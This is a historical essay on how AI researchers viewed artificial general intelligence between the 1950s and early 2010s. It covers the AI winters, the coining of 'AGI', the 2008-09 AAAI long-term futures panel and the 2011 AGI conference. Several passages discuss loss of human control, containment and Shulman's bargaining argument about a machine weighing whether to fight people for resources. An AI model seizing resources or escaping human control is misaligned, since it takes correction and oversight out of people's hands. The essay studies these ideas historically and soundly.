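# How AI researchers and technology companies regarded artificial general intelligence in the early 2010s

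## How general intelligence became an awkward subject in AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. In the early 2010s nobody had built one, and most artificial intelligence (AI) researchers did not present their work as an attempt to do so. They wrote programs that recognised speech, filtered spam or played chess. Many thought it was premature to talk about machines with general, human-level intelligence, and some found such talk embarrassing. A minority of researchers and company founders took the idea seriously, as a goal, a danger or both.

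AI research began in the 1950s with general intelligence as its aim. Its founders promised results within a generation but missed their deadlines, and the field twice lost funding and credibility as a result. By 2010, researchers who wanted to sound respectable usually avoided the subject.

### The vocabulary

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system built for one task or a few. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Many academics use the term "human-level AI", which means much the same as AGI.

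Neither is precise. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She has a point, since people are good at some kinds of thinking and bad at others. But the definition above requires only that one machine can do the range of mental work people do, which one could check in principle. It does not require a single faculty of general intelligence.

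A superintelligence would be an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers often blur the difference between superintelligence and AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of Marine Corps University, treats the terms as synonyms, which skips the step from human-level machines to far more capable ones. Someone can consistently expect machines to reach the human level and doubt that they will go far past it.

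The usual reason for expecting machines to surpass human intelligence is the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the argument in 1965. If a machine surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good assumed that each improvement would not make the next one much harder to find, which a sceptic could dispute. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* reproduces the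 passage, in which Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Good's proviso is an early statement of the concern about loss of control, which is that people could not correct or stop a capable machine whose behaviour they did not want. The singularity is a looser idea of a coming break in history caused by machine intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, wrote an influential essay on it in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil spread the term through popular books.

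### From general intelligence to separate problems

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on what they called "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The workshop met in 1956, and its attendees led the field for decades. Rodney Brooks (2018), a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, says human-level intelligence clearly inspired the early field, and thinks this goal attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years.

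The founders of AI expected to achieve general intelligence soon. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved in about a generation. They had some grounds for confidence, because early programs had proved theorems in logic and played a decent game of draughts, but the methods behind those programs did not work on messier problems.

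In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess AI research. His report, published the next year, concluded that no part of the field had produced discoveries with the major impact researchers had promised. The British government then ended its support for AI research in most universities. Around the same time, American agencies, under pressure from Congress, cut funding for undirected research. This was the first AI winter, a period when the field's funding and reputation fell after it failed to meet its promises.

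Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow subject. The Japanese government launched a large programme, and AI became a billion-dollar industry. Some veterans distrusted the boom. On a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank and others warned of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press and then to funders, and serious research would stop. The phrase "AI winter" comes from that discussion, by analogy with nuclear winter. The second winter came at the end of the decade, when companies found that expert systems were costly to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover.

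After that, researchers picked problems with measurable results, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, and borrowed rigorous tools from statistics. Many stopped calling their work AI and called it "machine learning" or "speech recognition" instead. The new approach was partly successful. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* contrasts the great progress on specific tasks, such as chess, diagnosis and forecasting, with human-like intelligence, which remained elusive.

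Success on separate problems did little to improve the reputation of general intelligence as a goal. The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed that once a program could do something, people stopped counting it as evidence of intelligence. Outsiders also remembered the promises AI researchers had made. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for *Skeptic* magazine, the computer scientist Peter Kassan called the whole quest futile.

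### Nilsson's complaint

Some AI researchers were unhappy with the field's more modest goals. Nils Nilsson of Stanford had worked in AI since the 1960s and helped build Shakey, an early mobile robot that planned its own actions. In 2005 he published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* in *AI Magazine*. The title can be read as a colleague scoffing at the idea or as Nilsson demanding that the field take it seriously.

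He argued that real human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. He therefore proposed what he called the employment test, which measures the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted engineers to pass it with general systems that could learn, and that people could teach as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than with a separate program for each job. Because the test yields a number, it answered the objection that general intelligence was too vague to work on.

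In a passage that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014), Nilsson was blunter about why colleagues avoided the subject. He thought concern for respectability had a "stultifying effect" on some researchers. Critics had once mocked AI as showy, and now that the field had made solid progress, these researchers did not want to risk its reputation again. As a result, he wrote, people concentrated on "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and moved away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence.

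Nilsson kept talking about the original goal. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture at Stanford on 15 April 2008, he took students through the approaches toward human-level AI and the state of the work at the time (Nilsson, 2008). In *Routes to the Summit*, he compared the goal to an unconquered peak and used the comparison to describe the field's achievements and detours. So a senior researcher could discuss the subject openly in the 2000s without losing his position, but this does not show that a junior one could. Nilsson's complaint about his colleagues is one man's impression, not a count.

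### A name for the old goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off arms races in which each side felt pressure to strike first. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. He noted that such systems would not have to be conscious.

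Gubrud also wrote about machines that would help to improve themselves and produce an "explosion of intelligence". He cited Vinge on the singularity and mentioned the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control. Nearly all the terms used in the later debate had appeared in writing by 1997, but where few AI researchers had reason to look.

The term came into use by a different route. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, with the working title "Real AI". The title implied that other people's AI was not real, and Goertzel knew it was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's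 paper only some years afterwards. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build AGI.

Goertzel chose not to use "strong AI", the term Kurzweil was using, for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were weak, which he thought needlessly insulting when Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. It also had a fixed meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided both problems, though Goertzel acknowledged that no real system is ever totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

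Giving the subject a more tactful name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), did not make it respectable. Legg told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". People who wanted to discuss it had their own conference series from 2008.

### Deep learning and the autumn of 2012

Deep learning, the technique that later changed many minds, was itself out of fashion. It is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's errors on a set of examples, and the program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce those errors. Over many rounds, the network learns its own representations of the data. In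 a network for photographs, early layers come to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects, although no engineer programmed them to do so. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* traces the later advances in vision and translation to backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had described in the 1980s, and to cheaper and better hardware.

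Most researchers had nevertheless given up on neural networks by 2009. The error signal tended to fade as it passed back through many layers, so deep networks learned badly. Computers were slow for the purpose, and labelled datasets were small. Rival methods such as support vector machines often did as well or better on the standard tests, and their training was mathematically guaranteed to reach the best available solution, unlike that of neural networks. A few groups carried on, including those of Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson has since written that it was "far from obvious" that known methods, with much faster computers and much bigger datasets, would work as spectacularly as they did.

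The ImageNet contest changed opinion. Programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled pictures. In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network that they had trained on two graphics processors. It failed to include the right label in its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the test pictures, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best team. The year before, the winning error rate had improved by only two or three percentage points.

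Autumn 2012 is a fair choice of starting date for the boom, though any single date is partly a convention, since several speech recognition groups had begun to adopt deep networks earlier. The margin was large, the organisers scored all entries in the same way, and the rush of research and company money into deep learning followed within months. That same autumn, a team led by George Dahl, one of Hinton's students, used deep networks to win a contest run by the drug company Merck on predicting the activity of molecules. None of this was AGI, since sorting photographs is as narrow a task as playing chess. But researchers who dismissed general intelligence in 2014 had seen results that did not exist in 2010.

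### Records and recollections

The evidence about what people believed in those years varies in quality. Some of it comes from documents, talks and surveys of the time, such as Nilsson's lecture slides or Gubrud's paper. The rest is what people who were there recalled later, when they knew how things had turned out and sometimes had a reputation or a company to protect.

Goertzel remembers that Springer published his book in 2005, but the book is dated 2007, which is also the year IBM gives for when he popularised the term. This discrepancy matters little. How experts reacted to the idea matters more, and memories of that are harder to check. In a 2023 TIME profile, Legg says that he has held the same forecast for more than two decades, an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and that Hinton and Bengio both "thought I was pretty crazy". A 2011 interview with the website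 LessWrong confirms that he held the forecast by then, but the profile relies on his own account for the earlier date and for what Hinton and Bengio thought of him. He may well be right, but this is a founder's story about having seen further than famous professors, so it calls for caution, as does the "lunatic fringe" remark, which he made long after the event.

Contemporary records can also mislead. If Nilsson was right about respectability, some researchers kept their larger hopes out of print, and a journal's lack of articles on general intelligence is weak evidence that its contributors never thought about it. Brooks believes the hope of human-level intelligence brought most researchers into the field.

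## The panel of leading researchers that examined long-term AI in 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures to consider a subject that most AI researchers avoided. The AAAI was the field's main scientific society, and Horvitz was a senior researcher at Microsoft Research. He chaired the panel of 25 prominent researchers with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but most doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow or that people would lose control of their machines on a large scale.

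### Why Horvitz convened the panel

Horvitz was responding to people outside the field, as he explained in John Markoff's New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Horvitz said that technologists had begun "replacing religion" in the previous five to eight years, and he compared their ideas to the Rapture, some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil's version of the singularity was popular in Silicon Valley, where an organisation called Singularity University had just begun to offer courses. Horvitz thought that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement.

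The panel's official charge, which AAAI keeps on its website, covered more than was needed to calm the public. Members had to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that machines would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. The charge names I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and promises a report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". It also raises the possibility of guidelines for research and of policies to constrain autonomous systems.

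A blogger with the initials JGF, in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), at first thought from Markoff's article that the panel did not sound terribly interesting, but two weeks later read the panel's charge and decided that the researchers were taking the matter seriously. Markoff also told JGF that he had learned the history of the singularity idea from interviewing Horvitz, so Horvitz knew where the argument came from and did not think of it only as a film plot.

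### The members and their meetings

Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, both of Stanford, sat on the panel. Thrun had led the team behind Stanley, a driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, and Ng would later publicly dismiss worries about superintelligence. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University had written a standard textbook on machine learning. Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington later ran the Allen Institute for AI. A few members had wider interests, such as Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edwina Rissland, who worked on AI and law.

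The panel did not include Kurzweil or anyone from the small field of machine ethics, which studies how to build moral constraints into machines. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on machine ethics, pointed out the field's absence on their blog, in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel is therefore good evidence of what established AI researchers thought, but we can learn little from it about how well they would have defended those views against well-prepared opponents.

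Horvitz divided the work among three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace of progress, public concerns, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the one on ethical and legal questions. The members talked by phone and email for several months and then met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

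AAAI dates the meeting to the weekend of 21 and 22 February 2009, while Markoff gives 25 February, a Wednesday. AAAI's dates are more likely, because another reporter also described a weekend meeting. AAAI's group photograph shows 19 people, but not Etzioni or Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who later became important to the panel's successor.

The meeting was private, and the members first described it to colleagues on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), allotted them an hour. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and six members spoke, including Mitchell, Tambe and Waltz. McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control, was not listed as a speaker.

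The fullest account of that session is *Smart machines*, a New Scientist article by MacGregor Campbell (2009). The members said they had agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle. Campbell explains human-level AI as a system capable of expertise across a range of domains, which is a lower bar than AGI. Estimates of when it might arrive ran from 20 years to 1,000. These are only the two extremes, so nearly all the members could have expected human-level AI within a lifetime, or nearly all could have expected it centuries later.

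Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the speakers, said that much AI research was not aimed at general intelligence and produced narrow AI, or what he called "idiot-savants". He also said that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries." Most panel members thought an intelligence explosion was theoretically possible but did not expect one in the foreseeable future. Campbell writes that this was because no existing project looked likely to lead to a system that could improve itself.

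### The interim report on the long term

The chairs published their findings in August 2009 in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report of a few pages (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It carries only the chairs' names, so it is their summary of the discussions and not a text that all 25 members signed.

The chairs began the part on the long term with the views of outsiders. The first subgroup, they wrote, had explored the concerns of lay people, which science fiction had popularised for decades. It noticed that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. The chairs cited Kurzweil as an example of utopian hopes, and popular novels and films about robots that escape control as examples of the fear of catastrophe.

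That list of people who held such views was incomplete. The charge had named Good, a statistician, but the interim report does not mention him. At least one member of the panel also took the singularity seriously. In *The Singularity*, a blog post of 31 July, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) described a chat with McAllester, the chair of the subgroup on control. McAllester would not commit to a date for the singularity, but he said it could come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

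McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help lines became helpful. Later, a computer would make a better version of itself, and that version would do the same. He called this the AI chain reaction. Computers would be able to do anything humans can do only after this second milestone. This is close to Good's argument, except that Good started from a machine that already surpassed people. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways no computer can. Both men were computer scientists rather than futurists or novelists, but the interim report did not reveal that computer scientists disagreed about this.

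The chairs summed up the majority view as "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They did not say how many members were sceptical or give any probabilities. The word "overall" allows for dissenters such as McAllester, but the summary does not mention them.

Even so, the members saw a use for research into better methods for "understanding and verifying" the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. To verify a program is to show, by mathematical proof or systematic checking, that it stays within specified limits for every input it could meet, not just those its makers tried. This is hard for conventional software and harder for a program that learns, because its behaviour depends on data as well as code. The members also reviewed work on behavioural rules for autonomous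 systems, which the chairs compared to the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories.

Some members went further and asked for technical work on the intelligence explosion. They wanted a better definition of the term and a classification of the ways machine intelligence might accelerate. The chairs thought such work would help people understand how likely these events were and what risks each kind carried.

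### Comfort without the reasons

The best-known part of the interim report is its advice on what to tell the public. The first subgroup suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It also wanted researchers to explain how AI could improve people's lives and to direct attention to nearer problems that someone could act on.

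But Horvitz and Selman did not give the experts' reasons for being comfortable. The closest thing to an argument comes later in the text, in a remark that AI scientists openly called progress somewhat disappointing. Together with the reason Campbell reported, that no current project could lead to self-improving machines, this makes a respectable case against an intelligence explosion in the next few years, but a weak one against an explosion in forty years. It also does not address whether people could control a very capable machine.

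The advice also conflicts somewhat with the request for research. Someone can think an event unlikely and still want a better estimate, but a campaign to reassure the public is harder to justify before anyone has properly defined the event.

In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin objected to the panel's reassurance. He grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the writer Jaron Lanier as people trying to soothe a public frightened by films. He agreed that most of the films were unrealistic and accepted that humans might keep control of the machines. But he argued that human control would not guarantee safety, because intelligent machines would serve their owners and not necessarily everyone else. He expected mass unemployment, invasion of privacy, robot armies serving dictators and unstable financial markets. He also thought that machines much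 more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born, and he wanted a public debate that did not start from assurances that there was nothing to worry about.

Hibbard's criticism is fair as applied to the outreach advice but less fair to the panel as a whole, because the other two subgroups had worked on such problems.

### The nearer-term worries

The second subgroup wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, so that a company could tailor a service to its customers without learning more about them than it needed. The subgroup also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and that could hand control back to a person smoothly.

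The panel also worried about deliberate misuse by criminals, organisations and hostile governments. The chairs knew of no cases, but they could imagine viruses that learned about a person over a long period and then secretly did something costly. At the Pasadena session, the members gave the example of a smartphone virus that monitors the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little guidance from the thieves. Mitchell said, "If we could do it, they could." The panel advised starting defensive research before there was evidence of such crimes. It did not urge the same precaution as strongly for loss of control.

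The third subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law was adequate. It was concerned with systems that make or advise on grave decisions, such as medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. It also discussed machines that appear to care for people but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a program of this kind, which asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz it was a great idea because he had no time for that himself.

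### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar deliberately recalled a 1975 meeting there, at which molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had already halted certain experiments because of possible hazards, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work could go on. Scientists often cite the meeting as a model of a profession regulating itself. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told Markoff that researchers should engage the public early, before the sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food.

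Horvitz and Selman only partly accepted the comparison. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and wanted their final report to be as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. But they said they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. The biologists had faced an urgent problem because they had only recently learned to modify genes, their field was moving fast and a moratorium was in force, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Some members thought any urgency about AI was mostly a perception among non-experts, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it.

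This was a reasonable description of AI in 2009, when neural networks were out of fashion and the ImageNet result was more than three years away. The chairs qualified it by noting that more AI applications were going into use and that toolkits were giving people outside research access to sophisticated methods. They did not discuss how much warning the field would have if progress stopped being graceful. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist.

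### Press coverage and the missing final report

Markoff's newspaper article about the panel appeared on 25 July 2009, before the chairs had published anything. Fortnow, who saw it on the front page, thought it read a bit like bad science fiction. The headline said that scientists worried machines may outsmart man, which is nearly the opposite of what the interim report said, but the text was more careful. Markoff wrote that the researchers generally discounted centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. He also wrote that they paid particular attention to crime. However, he began the article with a group of scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control, and he mentioned that some work might have to be done in a high-security laboratory.

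Mitchell told him the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone in very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist known for his warnings about technology, were far off in their predictions. He did not say he now thought they were right, but he came out wanting to speak up, especially about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

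Markoff expected a full report later that year, and the chairs also promised one. In 2012 Springer reprinted the interim report under the same title in a book of essays about the singularity. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) still said that the final report had not yet been issued. A 2026 copy of AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena but to no later document. The panel almost certainly never published a final report or the full reasons for its comfort.

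The book's editors printed two replies after the chapter. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the interim report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that one might not be far off and mentioned deep learning as a promising niche. He wrote that dismissing human-level machines might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose essay had helped start the discussion, was milder. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and he did not think anyone needed to be a lone voice warning about the singularity.

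### Later summaries of the panel

Members of the panel later described its findings rather differently. Grosz's 2015 conference slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed technical surprises that might lead to a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example, and differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control. In a slide talk with the same title, Horvitz (2016) summed up the long-term findings as "differences on concerns" about superintelligence, a need to study the control of behaviour, and the relevance of containment.

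Evidence from 2009 supports some of this. McAllester's remarks to Fortnow show there were differences, and the high-security laboratory in Markoff's article is a form of containment, although the chairs left it out of their report. The jump in capabilities lacks similar support. The interim report does not mention deep learning, and its chairs described progress as graceful and even disappointing. Somebody may well have raised the possibility at Asilomar, since Ng was there and was interested in neural networks. But a summary made after the deep learning boom is weak evidence that the panel foresaw it.

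### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought a single panel could not settle most of the questions it had raised, and he wanted a permanent one. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to colleagues at Stanford, who accepted it that June. His memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz 2014), describes a standing committee that would oversee the programme and, every five years, recruit a panel to spend about a year assessing AI and its effects on society. Grosz calls this the donors' memo in a set of slides, so Horvitz also helped pay for the study.

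Loss of control is the fourteenth of 18 topics listed in the memo, after subjects such as privacy, democracy, law, economics, warfare and criminal uses of AI. Horvitz also wrote that delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals, schools and roads would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had voiced.

The memo treats loss of control as a more open question than the interim report does. Horvitz described the possibility, which he credited to scientists as well as science fiction, that superintelligent machines would not follow human wishes and would threaten humanity. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. He wrote that studies could either calm people by showing that the danger was not feasible or guide efforts to make it less likely. In 2009 the panel's first subgroup had suggested telling the public that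 radical outcomes were unlikely. Horvitz now treated their likelihood as something to find out, although he thought that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". He also asked whether premature fear of the machines might slow or stop important research.

Many members of the 2008 panel also took part in AI100. Grosz chaired its standing committee, whose seven members included fellow 2008 panelists Horvitz, Mitchell and Alan Mackworth. Peter Stone, another 2008 panelist, chaired the first study panel, which included Etzioni, Tambe and two more. The study panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers the likely effects of AI on a typical North American city. The study panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

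### Microsoft

Horvitz, the most persistent organiser of these discussions, worked for Microsoft, but the evidence does not show that the company was thinking hard about AGI from 2008 onwards. He convened the first panel as president of AAAI, and the second project belonged to Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) presents him as the Stanford project's leader and quotes him wondering when the law would require telephone help lines to tell callers that they were talking to a machine. None of the documents from either project states a Microsoft policy on general intelligence or commits the company to research on controlling it.

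Microsoft did invest heavily in AI for its products. In January 2015 Horvitz said that more than a quarter of all attention and resources at his research unit went to AI, according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He was referring to work like that behind Cortana, the company's voice assistant, and he predicted that AI would be the next major area of competition between technology companies. He said of losing control of intelligent machines, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

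In *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, an article on Microsoft's website, Horvitz and Dietterich argued that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk to be very small and far in the future. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was less sure than Horvitz that a superintelligent computer would be harmless, and HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted the two men's views in its headline.

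## The AGI conference that Google hosted in 2011

In August 2011 Google hosted a conference at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, for people who openly wanted to build AGI. It was the fourth conference in an annual series, and more than 200 people registered. A few Google employees were interested enough to help organise it, but hosting the conference does not show that the company was trying to build AGI itself.

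### A small community with the old goal

The series grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Its leaders were Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University. The conference first met in Memphis in 2008, then in Arlington, Virginia, and in Lugano, Switzerland. Its supporters knew they were a minority. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel wrote in *2011 AI Experts* (2011) that human-level AI took up only a fraction of the field's efforts.

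Most of them worked in one of two ways. *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013) describes tutorials on both. One way was to build a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind. Programmers write modules for perception, memory, attention, reasoning and motivation, then connect them so that they share knowledge and control a single agent. They hope the combination will be generally intelligent even though each module is limited. Goertzel's project, OpenCog, took this approach.

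The other approach started from a mathematical theory of universal intelligence. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No computer can carry out this calculation, so researchers use AIXI as a standard of perfect behaviour and study how real machines fall short of it.

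### Four days in Mountain View

The conference ran from 3 to 6 August. It had sold out by 25 July, according to AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011), and was the largest in the series so far. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) begins with tutorials on the cognitive architectures OpenCog and LIDA and a talk by Noah Goodman of Stanford on programming languages for probabilistic reasoning. Workshops filled the second day.

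The conference formally opened on the second evening, after the banquet. Moshe Looks of Google Research, who chaired it, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the leading AI textbook, shared a 15-minute slot for opening remarks.

Some accounts give Norvig a bigger part. A March notice in AGI-11's *Accepted Papers* (2011) lists him as an invited speaker, and Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) say in the preface to the conference proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that he delivered a keynote. The final programme lists only the shared opening remarks, and it is the better guide because editors usually write a preface before the event. A full lecture on AGI by Google's director of research would have been a stronger sign of the company's interest than a short welcome.

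Goertzel then had 15 minutes to present the results of the AGI Roadmap Workshop, held at the University of Tennessee in 2009. The participants had not agreed on one route to AGI, so they proposed a range of tests for different systems, such as learning unfamiliar video games or coping with preschool activities. This was a sensible response to disagreement, but it also shows that the community was far from a shared research plan.

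Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer who had pioneered self-driving cars, gave the first keynote that evening. The next morning Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, presented the biological basis of mathematical ability as a challenge for AGI. Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist, and Zhongzhi Shi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also gave keynotes, and none of the four worked for Google.

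Cognitive architectures took up two of the five main sessions. The programme also included deep learning, more than a year before the ImageNet result. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the programme chairs, and colleagues from his Swiss laboratory gave a paper on fast deep networks for vision, and Goertzel had a poster on linking deep learning with symbolic reasoning.

The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes Goertzel as saying that participants noticed less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" and more of a sense of "business as usual" than at earlier meetings. As an organiser he had good reason to say so, but he was also conceding that the earlier conferences had felt somewhat maverick.

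### Talks on safety and social effects

The workshop on the future of AGI took place on the second afternoon. Its first part, on ethics, fit an introduction and eight talks into 80 minutes. Two of the speakers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, worked for the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of AGI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) describes both talks as joint work. Salamon discussed whether whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software, could help people build a safe AGI.

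Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* began with the difficulty of giving a machine exactly its designers' standards. An early system would not yet have the concepts those standards require, and much of what people want is implicit knowledge that would be hard to transfer. He proposed a less demanding approach. Resources would be useful for almost any goal, so if people securely controlled them, a machine would have reason to do as people asked.

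A powerful enough machine could simply take the resources, but Shulman was addressing machines that were unsure they would win a fight. He argued that most goals would make a machine averse to risk, and that designers could make it more so. Suppose people credibly offer a machine a quarter of everything it could use, while a fight would bring it everything or nothing. If it is indifferent to risk, it will fight if it puts its chance of winning above one in four. If the value it places on resources grows with their square root, a quarter is worth half as much to it as the whole, so it will fight only if it puts its chance above one in two.

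This argument shows only how conflict could be made less likely. Shulman acknowledged that a machine nearly certain of victory would still fight. For the bargain to prevent conflict, the machine also has to believe that people will keep their side of it.

Other speakers disagreed about the remedy. In his paper's title, Mark Waser called his scheme of universal benevolence "simpler, safer, and wiser" than "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's name for a machine with reliably good goals. Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed nine ways to make open-source AGI more likely to be friendly. They wanted people to develop advanced AGI soon, before there was enough technical infrastructure for groups with little concern for ethics to rush ahead by brute force. *Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, by Itamar Arel, is about a machine that learns from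 rewards, as animals do. Arel, who later criticised the AAAI panel's interim report, said that AGI could be either constructive or devastating for humanity.

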